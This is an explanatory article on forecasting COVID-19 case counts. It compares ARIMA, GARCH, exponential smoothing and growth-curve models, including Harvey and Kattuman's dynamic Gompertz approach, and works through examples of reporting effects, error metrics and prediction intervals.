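# ARIMA and GARCH models of COVID-19 case counts, and how they compare with growth models

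## Case counts and the models fitted to them

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models forecast a series of numbers from its own past values and the errors of earlier forecasts. They do not model infections, contacts or immunity. In 2020 and 2021, many researchers applied them to the COVID-19 case counts that health authorities published daily. A few added a GARCH model, best known from finance, which lets the size of the forecast errors vary over time. The main alternatives were simpler methods, namely straight lines and polynomials in time, weighted averages of recent observations, and growth curves such as the exponential and the logistic. An influential 2020 paper called ARIMA better than regression and exponential methods but did not test the claim. Judging that claim requires attention to what the counts measure, what each model assumes and how researchers score forecasts.

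### What the counts measure

A reported case is a person whose infection a health authority has recorded, usually after a positive test. The daily count depends on how many people caught the virus, how many could get a test, and how long the results took to reach the database. People who never took a test are missing from the count.

If authorities record a constant share of infections, the missing cases do not bias an estimate of growth, because recorded cases double when infections double. A change in the share does bias it. Suppose infections are flat while new laboratories raise the recorded share from 10% to 12% within a week. Reported cases rise by a fifth, and a model fitted to them will extrapolate growth that does not exist. *Predicting Subnational Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic Dynamics from Sociodemographic Indicators* (2016), on the West African Ebola epidemic, likewise says that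 random misreporting should not affect its estimates much, but that systematic differences in reporting may make estimated growth rates misleading.

Cases are also recorded late, and unevenly through the week. *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* (2020) used power spectrum analysis to split daily U.S. case counts into cycles of different lengths, and found a clear peak at 7.0 days. Deaths had the same cycle. Much of this pattern seems to reflect the working week. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* (2022) found that in one Massachusetts county, reported tests were 2.0 to 2.3 times as likely on a weekday as on a Sunday.

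Not everyone accepted testing as the whole story. *Periodic Oscillations in Daily Reported Infections and Deaths for Coronavirus Disease 2019* (2020) pointed out that the share of tests coming back positive oscillated too, which might mean more transmission on certain days. A cleaner comparison came later, from British deaths. *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series* (2025) sorted the same deaths by the date of the report and by the date on the death certificate, and found a strong weekly cycle in the first series and none in the second. So reporting alone can produce the cycle. (This is weaker evidence about infections, because the time from infection to death varies enough between patients to blur a weekly rhythm in transmission.)

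A seven-day moving average, the mean of a day and the three days on either side of it, removes most of the weekly cycle but creates two problems for forecasters. It needs three days of later data, so it must either stop three days before the data end or use only the current and earlier days and lag behind the epidemic. Neighbouring averages also share six of their seven days, which makes the smoothed series look more predictable from its own past than the raw one.

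The weekday pattern in case counts differs between places and changes over time, so a modeller cannot estimate it once and subtract it from all later counts. *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases allow accurate 2-week predictions of COVID-19* (2024) found that European counts for 2020 were about 20% low on Mondays and Tuesdays, while Swiss counts dropped on Sundays and Mondays. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* (2025) found a regular weekly cycle in Germany that changed shape in late December 2020. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* (2026) reports that the weekly low point across US states moved from Tuesday early in the pandemic to Saturday in the Omicron wave.

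### Daily counts, cumulative counts and growth

Two series come out of the same records. Write $N(t)$ for daily new cases, the infections reported on day $t$, and $C(t)$ for cumulative cases, the running total. Then

$$C(t) = C(t-1) + N(t).$$

The total can fall only when someone corrects the records. For example, *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2014) notes that Ebola totals included suspected cases, so they could drop when tests ruled some of those out.

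A cumulative curve looks much smoother than a daily one because each total includes all earlier counts, so an error in one day's count changes the total only slightly. This smoothness tempts people to fit curves to cumulative counts. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* (2014), another Ebola paper, warns against doing so with standard least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. The method assumes independent observations, but successive totals share the same earlier counts and reporting errors. An analyst who ignores this will usually report far too much certainty. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) warns more broadly that some common fitting practices produce large forecast errors and also understate uncertainty, which hides those errors.

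The growth rate is the day-to-day change in the logarithm of daily new cases:

$$r_t = \ln N(t) - \ln N(t-1).$$

The daily growth rate $r$ is the change in the logarithm of the case count from one day to the next, and for small values it is roughly the percentage change. A growth rate of 0.10 means about 10.5% more cases each day. If the rate stays constant, cases double every $\ln 2 / r$ days, which for 0.10 is 6.9 days; if it is negative, they halve every $\ln 2 / |r|$ days. Weekday reporting patterns can obscure the growth rate in day-to-day changes, since a 20% dip on a Monday shifts the logarithm by −0.22, more than twice the size of the growth rate in the example. Comparing each day with the same weekday a week earlier, and dividing the change in the logarithm by seven, cancels a stable weekly pattern.

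Some papers, such as *Exploring COVID-19 Daily Records of Diagnosed Cases and Fatalities* (2021), compute the growth rate and doubling time from cumulative counts instead. Under steady exponential growth, the choice makes no difference. *Alternative graphical displays for the monitoring of epidemic outbreaks* (2020) shows that if the total $C(t)$ grows by a fixed fraction $g$ each day, daily cases equal $C(t)\,g/(1+g)$, a constant share of the total, so both series grow at the same rate. Otherwise the two rates can differ. If an epidemic has a steady 1,000 new cases a day and 20,000 cases so far, the growth rate of daily cases is zero. But the growth rate of cumulative cases is $\ln(21{,}000/20{,}000)$, or about 0.049, which gives a doubling time of 14 days.

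### Trends and growth curves

The simplest forecasting models treat the count as a function of time. A trend regression fits a straight line or a polynomial. A growth model fits a curve based on some assumption about how epidemics behave, such as a ceiling on the final number of cases. In the table, $y$ can be either kind of count, $C$ is the cumulative count, and $K$ is its eventual ceiling.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption |
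|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | $y(t) = a + bt$ | The count changes by the same number every day. |
| Quadratic trend | $y(t) = a + bt + ct^2$ | The daily change itself rises or falls by a constant amount. |
| Exponential | $y(t) = A e^{rt}$ | The count grows by the same percentage every day, without limit. |
| Logistic | $C(t) = K / (1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)})$ | Growth slows in proportion to the share of $K$ already reached, and daily cases peak at half of $K$. |
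| Gompertz | $C(t) = K \exp(-e^{-r(t-t_0)})$ | Growth slows earlier, with the peak at about 37% of $K$ and a long decline after it. |
| Richards | $C(t) = K (1 + \nu e^{-r(t-t_0)})^{-1/\nu}$ | An extra parameter $\nu$ sets where the peak falls; $\nu = 1$ gives the logistic curve. |

Taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line, so the curve is easy to fit with a linear regression on the log counts, as *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt* (2021) notes in its analysis of Italian data. The categories "regression" and "exponential growth" therefore overlap more than their names suggest.

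The logistic curve is harder to fit early in an epidemic. Long before the midpoint $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is close to a plain exponential, $K e^{-r t_0} e^{rt}$. Early data determine $r$ and the product $K e^{-r t_0}$, but many pairs of $K$ and $t_0$ give the same product, so an epidemic with a ceiling of 50,000 cases can at first look the same as one with a ceiling of five million. A logistic forecast made before growth departs from the exponential therefore depends mostly on a guess about $K$.

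Exponential *smoothing* is something else altogether, though papers often call both methods "exponential". It forecasts from a weighted average of past observations, with weights that shrink by a constant factor the further back they go. In its simplest form the current level $\ell_t$ is

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, today's count has weight 0.5, yesterday's 0.25, the day before's 0.125. The forecast for every future day is the current level, a flat line, as the course book chapter *ARIMA Models* shows. In an epidemic that doubles every week, an exponential growth curve predicts twice today's cases a week from now, and simple exponential smoothing predicts slightly fewer than today's. Holt's method, a common extension, adds a smoothed slope and so forecasts a straight line. A statement that some model beats "exponential"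 methods means little until one knows which of these the writer had in mind.

### ARIMA

ARIMA predicts the series from its own recent behaviour rather than from the date, and it has three parts.

The autoregressive part is a regression of the series on its last $p$ values. The moving-average part, an unlucky name because it has nothing to do with the seven-day average, adds the last $q$ forecast errors, so that a surprise yesterday can shift the forecast today. Both parts require a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlations over time stay constant. An epidemic curve is plainly not that. The "integrated" part deals with the problem by differencing: the model works on the change from one day to the next, or on the change in the change, and adds the predicted changes back up at the end. If $w_t$ is the series after $d$ rounds of differencing, ARIMA(p,d,q) is

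$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the unpredictable error on day $t$ and the $\phi$, $\theta$ and $c$ are constants to estimate. (Some authors write the $\theta$ terms with minus signs, which flips the published coefficients and changes nothing else.)

An ARIMA(1,1,0) model with $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and no constant predicts that each daily change in cases will be half the previous one. If a region reported 900 cases yesterday and 1,000 today, the model predicts increases of 50 tomorrow and 25 the day after, giving 1,050 and then 1,075 cases. The forecasts level off at 1,100. The model doesn't represent transmission, and its coefficient is an average over the period used to fit it, so a break, meaning a lasting change in the process such as a lockdown, can ruin the forecast.

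Analysts choose $p$, $d$ and $q$ using a method named after George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose 1970 textbook popularised ARIMA modelling, according to OTexts' *Further reading*. Freie Universität Berlin's *ARIMA modelling in R* lists the usual steps. The analyst plots the data and looks for unusual values, takes logarithms if the fluctuations grow with the level (case counts usually need this), and differences the series until it looks stationary.

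The next step is to plot the autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between the series and itself $k$ days earlier, and the partial autocorrelation is what remains after accounting for the shorter lags. MathWorks' *Select ARIMA Model for Time Series Using Box-Jenkins Methodology* explains how to read the plots. Partial autocorrelations that stop abruptly after a few lags, while the autocorrelations fade slowly, point to an autoregressive model. The reverse pattern points to a moving-average model. If both fade slowly, the model probably needs both parts. Weekly reporting patterns appear as spikes at lags 7 and 14. A seasonal ARIMA model handles them by adding terms at those lags or by subtracting from each value the value a week earlier.

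The plots rarely single out one model, so the analyst fits several candidates and picks the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of estimated parameters and $L$ the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. More parameters always raise the likelihood or leave it unchanged, and the $2k$ is the charge for them. For short series, which early COVID-19 series were, a corrected version called AICc charges more. The last step is to check the residuals, the errors left over after fitting. They should look like white noise, with no correlation from one day to another. If some correlation remains, the analyst goes back and tries another model.

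Many papers use AIC too broadly, since it only compares models of the same data within one class. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, a page of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, explains that AIC cannot rank an ARIMA model against an exponential smoothing model, because the two classes compute the likelihood differently. It also cannot rank ARIMA models with different $d$, because for daily counts a model with $d=1$ assigns a probability to the daily changes and one with $d=2$ to the changes in those changes. For the same reason, AIC cannot compare a fit to cumulative cases with a fit to daily cases. The standard argument for AIC, which *AIC and Cross Entropy* sketches, also assumes that the candidate family contains the true process. A low AIC on March data does not guarantee good forecasts for April if the process changed in between.

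The same textbook page shows that in-sample fit, the match to the data used for estimation, can be a poor guide to forecast accuracy. On 20 years of quarterly cement production, an ARIMA model and an exponential smoothing model both left residuals that looked like white noise. ARIMA fitted slightly better, with a typical error of 0.1001 against 0.1022. On the later years, which OTexts held out from both models, both errors nearly doubled and ARIMA did worse, at 0.1996 against 0.1839.

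### GARCH

An ordinary ARIMA model assumes that its errors have the same variance every day. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, dropped that assumption. In Engle's ARCH model, the errors still average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, but the recent past helps predict the size of the next one. The model estimates the conditional variance, which is the variance of the next error given everything observed so far. When Engle applied the model to British inflation, the estimated variance rose sharply in the 1970s. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, let the conditional variance also depend on its own past values. This generalized model is called GARCH.

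The version almost everyone uses is GARCH(1,1). It has one equation for the mean and one for the variance:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \sqrt{h_t}\, z_t,$$

$$h_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha \varepsilon_t^2 + \beta h_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the forecast from another model, $z_t$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $h_t$ is the conditional variance. ARCH is the version without the $\beta h_t$ term. *Hybrid time series and machine learning models for forecasting cardiovascular mortality* (Teja and Rayalu, 2025) describes a two-stage procedure in which an ARIMA model supplies $\mu_t$ and the analyst then fits GARCH to its residuals.

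*GARCH 101*, by Engle, illustrates the variance equation with a stock trader's forecast. The long-run standard deviation of daily returns is 1%, yesterday's forecast of today's standard deviation was 2%, and today's return was a surprise of 3%. With weights typical of daily financial data (0.02 on the long-run variance, 0.90 on the last forecast and 0.08 on the new squared error), the next variance is $0.02 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 4 + 0.08 \times 9 = 4.34$. This is a standard deviation of about 2.08%, so one large surprise raises the forecast only a little. When future surprises can't be predicted, the forecast variance returns gradually to its long-run value, $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, provided that $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. With these weights, half the gap closes in about 34 days.

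The equation squares the error, so a day with 500 more cases than expected has the same effect on $h$ as a day with 500 fewer. GARCH describes volatility, the size of the unpredictable movements, and leaves their direction to the mean equation.

GARCH models suit financial returns very well. The direction of returns is close to unpredictable, but large moves tend to follow large moves of either sign and calm days tend to follow calm days, a pattern known as volatility clustering. Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, recalls that ARCH and GARCH were both first applied to inflation and attributes their later success to this pattern in financial data. With case counts, however, a health authority most wants to know the direction over days and weeks.

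### Measuring forecast error

A forecast has an origin, the last date whose data it may use, and a horizon, the number of days it looks ahead. Its error is the actual value minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. Three averages of such errors turn up throughout the COVID-19 literature:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_t|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|.$$

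The mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are in cases, so a large country will have larger errors than a small one even if its forecasts are just as good. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* notes that minimising MAE leads to forecasts of the median and minimising RMSE to forecasts of the mean. Squaring also makes RMSE much more sensitive to a few days with very large errors. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) has no units, so authors like it for comparing countries. But *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows that MAPE becomes enormous or infinite when the actual values are tiny or zero, and small regions did report days without a case. The paper proposes dividing the errors by the average in-sample error of the naive forecast, which uses the last observed value as the prediction.

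Checking a forecaster's stated uncertainty requires a separate measure, coverage, which is how often prediction intervals contain the actual value. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a given probability. If 95% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, they are far too narrow, however good the central forecasts are.

MAPE has another weakness that matters more for COVID-19 than its problem with zero counts. Suppose a country has 100,000 cumulative cases, and a model predicts 1,200 new cases for the next day, but 1,000 are reported.

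| Series | Forecast | Actual | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily new cases | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Cumulative cases | 101,200 | 101,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

The same forecast error is about 100 times smaller as a percentage of the cumulative count than of the daily count, because the running total is about 100 times the daily count. This factor increases as long as the total grows proportionally faster than the daily count. The naive forecast for a cumulative series, which predicts no new cases, would be off by 1,000 cases, a 100% error on daily counts but just under 1% on cumulative counts. At longer horizons, the cumulative error is the sum of the daily errors since the forecast origin, so it can grow, or shrink when an overestimate one day offsets an underestimate on another.

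## What ARIMA assumes about growth

An ARIMA model's short-run coefficients matter less the further ahead it forecasts. The forecast soon settles into one of a few simple shapes, depending on how many times the analyst differenced the series, whether the model has a constant, and whether the counts are in logarithms. For an epidemic, these three choices amount to an assumption about growth.

### Long-run forecast paths

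Let $T$ be the forecast origin and $h$ the horizon in days. To forecast the differenced series $w_t$, the analyst replaces future errors with their average, zero. More than $q$ days ahead, the past errors have dropped out of the formula too, and only the autoregressive part remains:

$$\hat w_{T+h} = c + \phi_1 \hat w_{T+h-1} + \dots + \phi_p \hat w_{T+h-p}.$$

Because $w_t$ is stationary, these forecasts converge to its mean, $\mu = c/(1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_p)$. Notes from Lancaster University show that with one autoregressive term, the gap between the forecast and the mean shrinks by a constant factor each day. With two terms, the forecast can also oscillate around the mean, with the oscillations shrinking over time.

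The analyst then adds the predicted changes back up. With $d=1$, each distant day adds about $\mu$ to the forecast, and with $d=2$ each distant day adds about $\mu$ to the daily change itself. The long-run paths are therefore

$$d=1:\ \ \hat y_{T+h} \approx a + \mu h, \qquad\qquad d=2:\ \ \hat y_{T+h} \approx a + bh + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu h^2.$$

The last few observations determine $a$ and $b$, while $\mu$ is an average over the whole estimation period. If the model has no constant, $\mu$ and the last term of each formula are zero.

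The short-run effects fade in the earlier ARIMA(1,1,0) example, whose forecasts levelled off at 1,100 cases. Notes from the University of Leicester give the exact forecast $h$ days ahead as $c_1 + c_2\phi_1^h$. The plateau is $c_1 = (y_T - \phi_1 y_{T-1})/(1-\phi_1)$, so its height depends only on the last two counts and the coefficient $\phi_1$. In the example, the forecast is $1{,}100 - 100 \times 0.5^h$, which is within one case of the plateau after a week. The notes compare the process to a particle that moves through a thick fluid and slows down unless something pushes it again.

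R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* lists the long-run path for each combination of $d$ and constant. The right-hand column below gives the result of applying the same model to logged counts and converting the forecast back to cases.

| Model | Raw counts | Logged counts |
|---|---|---|
| $d=1$, no constant | Flat | Flat |
| $d=1$, constant | Straight line, with the average daily change as its slope | Exponential, at the average growth rate |
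| $d=2$, no constant | Straight line, with a slope from the last few observations | Exponential, at the most recent growth rate |
| $d=2$, constant | Quadratic | A bell-shaped curve, or growth faster than exponential |

Whether a model includes a constant may depend on the software's default setting. Oracle's *ARIMA Constants* explains that the automatic setting in the company's forecasting program omits the constant from any differenced model. An analyst who differences the data once and accepts that setting will get a forecast that flattens out, even if cases are rising steeply.

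The forecast also depends on whether the analyst models cumulative or daily cases. Daily cases are the day-to-day change in cumulative cases, so an ARIMA(p,2,q) model of cumulative cases is the same as an ARIMA(p,1,q) model of daily cases. Without a constant, it forecasts a straight line for cumulative cases, which may look like steady growth on a chart but means that daily cases stop rising.

### Logged counts and steady growth

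A random walk with drift, which is ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, predicts that each value will equal the last one plus a fixed amount. On logged counts that amount is a growth rate:

$$\ln \hat y_{T+h} = \ln y_T + \mu h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat y_{T+h} = y_T\, e^{\mu h}.$$

An ARIMA model can produce the same kind of exponential forecast as a growth curve. But the ARIMA forecast starts from the latest count, while a fitted curve may pass above or below that count.

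Suppose daily cases grow by 10% a day over five days: 100, 110, 121, 133.1 and 146.4. If growth continues at this rate, there will be 285 cases a day after another week and 556 after two. The forecasts differ widely even though the data contain no noise.

| Forecast from day 5 | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,0), the naive forecast | 146 | 146 |
| Straight line fitted by regression | 226 | 308 |
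| ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant | 228 | 309 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 240 | 333 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) with a constant | 270 | 449 |
| Logged random walk with drift | 285 | 556 |
| Outcome if 10% growth continues | 285 | 556 |

ARIMA(0,2,0) repeats the last daily increase, 13.3 cases, every day. True increases grow with the epidemic and reach 25.9 on the seventh day. The forecast is 16% too low after a week and 40% too low after two. Adding a constant lets the increases grow, but only by a fixed amount each day, so the forecast still falls behind.

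The logged model is more accurate here because the example follows its assumption exactly. If cases had risen by 13.3 every day, ARIMA(0,2,0) on raw counts would have forecast them exactly, and the logged model's forecast would have been too high.

Real counts also contain reporting errors. Suppose a laboratory delay lowers the fifth count by 20%, to 117.1, while the epidemic keeps growing as before. ARIMA(0,2,0) then extrapolates a fall of 16 cases a day, so it forecasts five cases after a week and a negative number the day after. The logged random walk with drift forecasts 154 after a week, little more than half the true 285, because the bad count lowers both its starting point and its estimated growth rate. A straight line fitted by regression to the same logged counts does better, at 183, because it fits all five counts rather than starting from the last one. Moving-average terms would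 give an ARIMA model some of the same protection by making its forecast depend less on the latest count.

### Exponential smoothing as a special case

Simple exponential smoothing, the weighted average that forecasts a flat line, turns out to be an ARIMA model. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* rewrites its equation as a correction to the previous level: $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$, where $e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1}$ is the latest forecast error. Since $y_t = \ell_{t-1} + e_t$, the change from one day to the next is

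$$y_t - y_{t-1} = (\ell_{t-1} - \ell_{t-2}) + e_t - e_{t-1} = e_t - (1-\alpha)e_{t-1}.$$

This is ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant, with $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$. If $\alpha$ is 1, yesterday's error term disappears and the method becomes the naive forecast.

Holt's linear method adds a slope $b_t$ and corrects it by a fraction $\beta$ of each error:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \beta e_t.$$

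Differencing once removes the level, and differencing again removes the slope, leaving only errors:

$$\Delta^2 y_t = e_t + (\alpha+\beta-2)\,e_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-2},$$

where $\Delta^2$ stands for two rounds of differencing. That is ARIMA(0,2,2), and the coefficients match those that OTexts lists. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives the ARIMA(0,2,0) of the worked example. On logged counts, Holt's method forecasts exponential growth at a rate it keeps revising. A "damped" version, whose slope shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens, corresponds to ARIMA(1,1,2).

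The trend regression is also a boundary case of the family. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, the right-hand side becomes $\Delta^2 e_t$, and a straight line plus independent errors, $y_t = a + bt + e_t$, satisfies the equation exactly. Holt's method never revises its slope with these settings, while higher values let the slope follow recent data. In practice, regression and ARIMA therefore often differ in how quickly they discount old observations.

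Comparing ARIMA with exponential smoothing therefore partly means comparing a family of models with its own members. The overlap is incomplete. As OTexts points out, some exponential smoothing methods are non-linear and have no ARIMA equivalent, and many ARIMA models have no smoothing equivalent. But simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method correspond to ARIMA(0,1,1) and ARIMA(0,2,2), so an analyst who searches through ARIMA models that include these two, with free coefficients, can match either method's in-sample fit and will usually improve on it. For these two methods, a closer in-sample fit is therefore almost no evidence that ARIMA forecasts better.

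The larger ARIMA family has no such advantage on held-out data, since it also contains more poor models that could be selected. OTexts compared automatically selected exponential smoothing and ARIMA models on Australian air passenger numbers, repeatedly forecasting one period ahead. The mean squared error was 7.86 for exponential smoothing and 9.62 for ARIMA.

### Practical strengths

ARIMA is attractive for forecasting a new epidemic because it needs only past case counts. Compartmental models, the standard epidemiological alternative, divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how people move between them. They require values for infectiousness, the duration of infection and patterns of contact. According to a University of Cambridge summary of research on COVID-19 forecasting, much of this was unknown, so the models had to rely on many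 assumptions.

The econometrician Francis Diebold defended this approach in *Time Series Modeling of COVID-19 Paths* (2020), a post on the blog No Hesitations. Diebold argued that forecasters generally do not need a deep understanding of structure, and described the basic compartmental model as an intentional simplification of a much more complex reality. This defence applies to forecasts that assume no new intervention. Diebold saw a role for structural models in answering questions about a policy's effect, because they can represent causes.

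ARIMA models are also quick to update. When a new count arrives, the analyst can calculate the latest forecast error and put it into the equation without re-estimating the coefficients. In simple exponential smoothing, the new forecast is the old forecast plus $\alpha$ times the error.

They also need little data, in that a random walk with drift has only a drift and an error variance to estimate. But even these estimates are poor when the series is short, as it always is in the first weeks of an epidemic. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* treats the model's coefficients as known, on the grounds that estimation errors have no serious effect unless the series is short.

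### Prediction intervals and model uncertainty

The model supplies prediction intervals along with the forecast. For the logged random walk with drift, the errors of successive days accumulate, so the variance of the forecast error after $h$ days is $h\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one day's error. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.10, roughly 10% of daily cases. With normally distributed errors and a known drift, the 95% interval around the forecast of 285 runs from 170 to 479. It is lopsided because the errors multiply. (For the same reason 285 is the median of the forecast distribution, and the mean is about 4% higher.)

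Those limits ignore uncertainty about the growth rate. Five counts give only four daily changes, and an average of four changes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.05. An error in the growth rate affects the forecast every day, so its contribution to the variance rises with the square of the horizon:

$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\right),$$

with $n = 4$ here. After seven days the second term is 12.25, against 7 for the first. The corrected interval runs from 121 to 674, and even this assumes that $\sigma$ is known.

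ARIMA forecast intervals assume that the chosen model is correct and that the growth process will stay as it was. Their width depends heavily on the choice of $d$. For simple exponential smoothing, the variance after $h$ days is $\sigma^2\{1+(h-1)\alpha^2\}$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the standard deviation a week ahead is about 1.6 times the one-day value. The multiple is 2.6 for ARIMA(0,1,0) and 11.8 for ARIMA(0,2,0), because in the latter each error changes the slope as well as the level. The one-day $\sigma$ will differ between models of the same data, but rarely by enough to cancel such a gap.

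### Susceptible people, ceilings and negative counts

An epidemic slows as people become immune, because infected people meet fewer people they can infect. In the simplest compartmental model, if each case infects two others at the start, infections stop growing once half the population is immune. ARIMA contains no count of susceptible people, so nothing in it produces that slowdown.

Over a week or two early in an epidemic, this hardly matters, because too few people have caught the virus to slow its spread. Over months, it leads to impossible forecasts. If the 10% growth in the example continued, the running total would pass ten million after 92 days and keep rising, even in a country of ten million people.

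When an epidemic declines, models of raw counts have the opposite problem and can forecast negative cases. If cases fall from 500 to 450 in a day, ARIMA(0,2,0) forecasts zero cases nine days later and −50 the day after that. The lower end of a prediction interval can become negative long before the central forecast does. Taking logarithms rules out negative forecasts but doesn't work for days with no cases, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

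For a health authority, the most serious limitation of the usual ARIMA models is probably that they cannot forecast a peak, except as a short-run fluctuation. Their forecasts otherwise follow a flat line, a straight line or an exponential curve, none of which has a turning point. Adding a constant with $d=2$ can bend the path downwards, but the curvature is an average over the whole estimation period.

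### Harvey and Kattuman's models

*Time Series Models Based on Growth Curves with Applications to Forecasting Coronavirus* (Harvey and Kattuman, 2020) combines the two approaches. It starts with a growth curve, which has a peak and a ceiling, and lets the curve's rate drift over time as a time-series model would.

The idea is easiest to see with the Gompertz curve, $C(t) = K\exp(-e^{-r(t-t_0)})$. Let $g$ be the proportional growth of the cumulative total, that is, new cases divided by the total so far. On a Gompertz curve $g = re^{-r(t-t_0)}$, so its logarithm is a straight line that slopes downwards:

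$$\ln g(t) = \delta + \gamma t, \qquad \gamma = -r < 0.$$

The ceiling $K$ no longer appears, so an analyst can fit the line without guessing the eventual size of the epidemic, then calculate the ceiling from the forecast. In daily data, $g_t = N(t)/C(t-1)$.

A fixed straight line is too rigid for an epidemic in which policies and behaviour change. Harvey and Kattuman therefore let the line's slope vary. Harvey and Kattuman (2021), in *A farewell to R*, give the version that they found most useful for tracking an epidemic, the dynamic Gompertz model:

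$$\ln g_t = \delta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \delta_t = \delta_{t-1} + \gamma_{t-1}, \qquad \gamma_t = \gamma_{t-1} + \zeta_t.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the current height of the line, $\gamma_t$ is its slope, $\varepsilon_t$ is daily noise and $\zeta_t$ is a small random change in the slope. If the variance of $\zeta_t$ is zero, the model reduces to a fixed Gompertz curve. The larger that variance is relative to the noise, the faster the slope responds to new data. The paper suggests a ratio of 0.005 as a reasonable default. With that ratio, the slope estimate gives positive weight to the last four days and negative weight to the 17 before them, so in effect it compares the two periods.

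Differencing $\ln g_t$ twice removes the line and leaves only the errors from the current day and the previous two days. The model is therefore an ARIMA(0,2,2) with restricted coefficients, applied to the logarithm of $g$ instead of the case count. Its long-run forecast is a straight line, as in any model with $d=2$ and no constant. But if the slope is negative, a straight line in $\ln g$ means a Gompertz curve in cases, with a peak and a ceiling.

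To turn the line into a case forecast, the analyst works forward one day at a time: $\hat g_{T+h} = \exp(\delta_T + \gamma_T h)$, multiplied by the previous day's forecast total, gives new cases, and adding these gives the next total. Ashby, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting epidemic trajectories*, which documents software for the method, also derives the date of the peak. The growth rate of daily cases is approximately $g_t + \gamma_t$, so cases peak when $g$ has fallen to $-\gamma$. This happens

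$$\frac{\ln(-\gamma_T/g_T)}{\gamma_T}$$

days after the forecast origin. Take $g_T = 0.10$ and $\gamma_T = -0.05$. Daily cases are growing by about 5% a day, and a logged random walk with that drift would forecast 5% growth forever. The dynamic Gompertz model forecasts a peak in 14 days and a final total about 7.4 times the current one.

The main result of the 2020 paper, according to the University of Cambridge summary, is that the models can make good forecasts before cases or deaths peak, unlike most standard time-series models. The paper illustrates this with data from the United Kingdom and Germany. Such forecasts are possible because $\ln g$ can slope downwards while daily cases are still rising.

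The peak date is very sensitive to the slope, though. In an application to German cases in June 2020, Harvey and Kattuman's slope estimate had a standard deviation of 0.0276. Changing the slope in the example by that much in either direction puts the peak between 3 and 67 days ahead, and the final total between 3.6 and 87 times the current one. The ceiling is still hard to estimate from early data, although the difficulty now lies in a single parameter. Harvey and Kattuman say that any modelling is very difficult at the start of an epidemic, when growth is close to exponential, and suggest starting with a slope of zero.

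For England, they fitted the model to daily cases from early November 2020 to 4 February 2021, and its forecasts for the next two weeks captured both the trend and the weekday pattern. This was a fairly easy test of the growth-curve part. By then $g$ was only 0.0044 and the slope was −0.046, so daily cases were falling by about 4% a day almost regardless of $g$. Holt's method on logged daily cases, with the same slope, would have forecast nearly the same decline.

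A new wave can make the slope positive, and the forecast then has no upper limit. Harvey and Kattuman advise against forecasting growth rates from the model when this happens. Ashby and colleagues instead restart the cumulative total from zero when a wave begins and set the slope to zero, which imposes exponential growth until a slowdown appears in the data.

Ocakverdi (2020), in *Time Series Methods for Modelling the Spread of Epidemics*, fitted versions with fixed and drifting slopes to Turkey's cumulative cases during the first wave. The fixed Gompertz curve levelled off too early and gave the lowest final total. After Turkey began to ease restrictions at the start of June, growth in the total rose significantly above its earlier trend. The drifting version adapted without an extra term for the policy change. Its forecasts from before and after the reopening differed markedly, so it had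 not predicted the change and adjusted only once the new data arrived.

The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) used the models for a regular British COVID-19 tracker. NIESR compared its forecasts from 12 August with the cases England reported over the next four weeks. It judged the method accurate, but only when the conditions that affect transmission are relatively stable.

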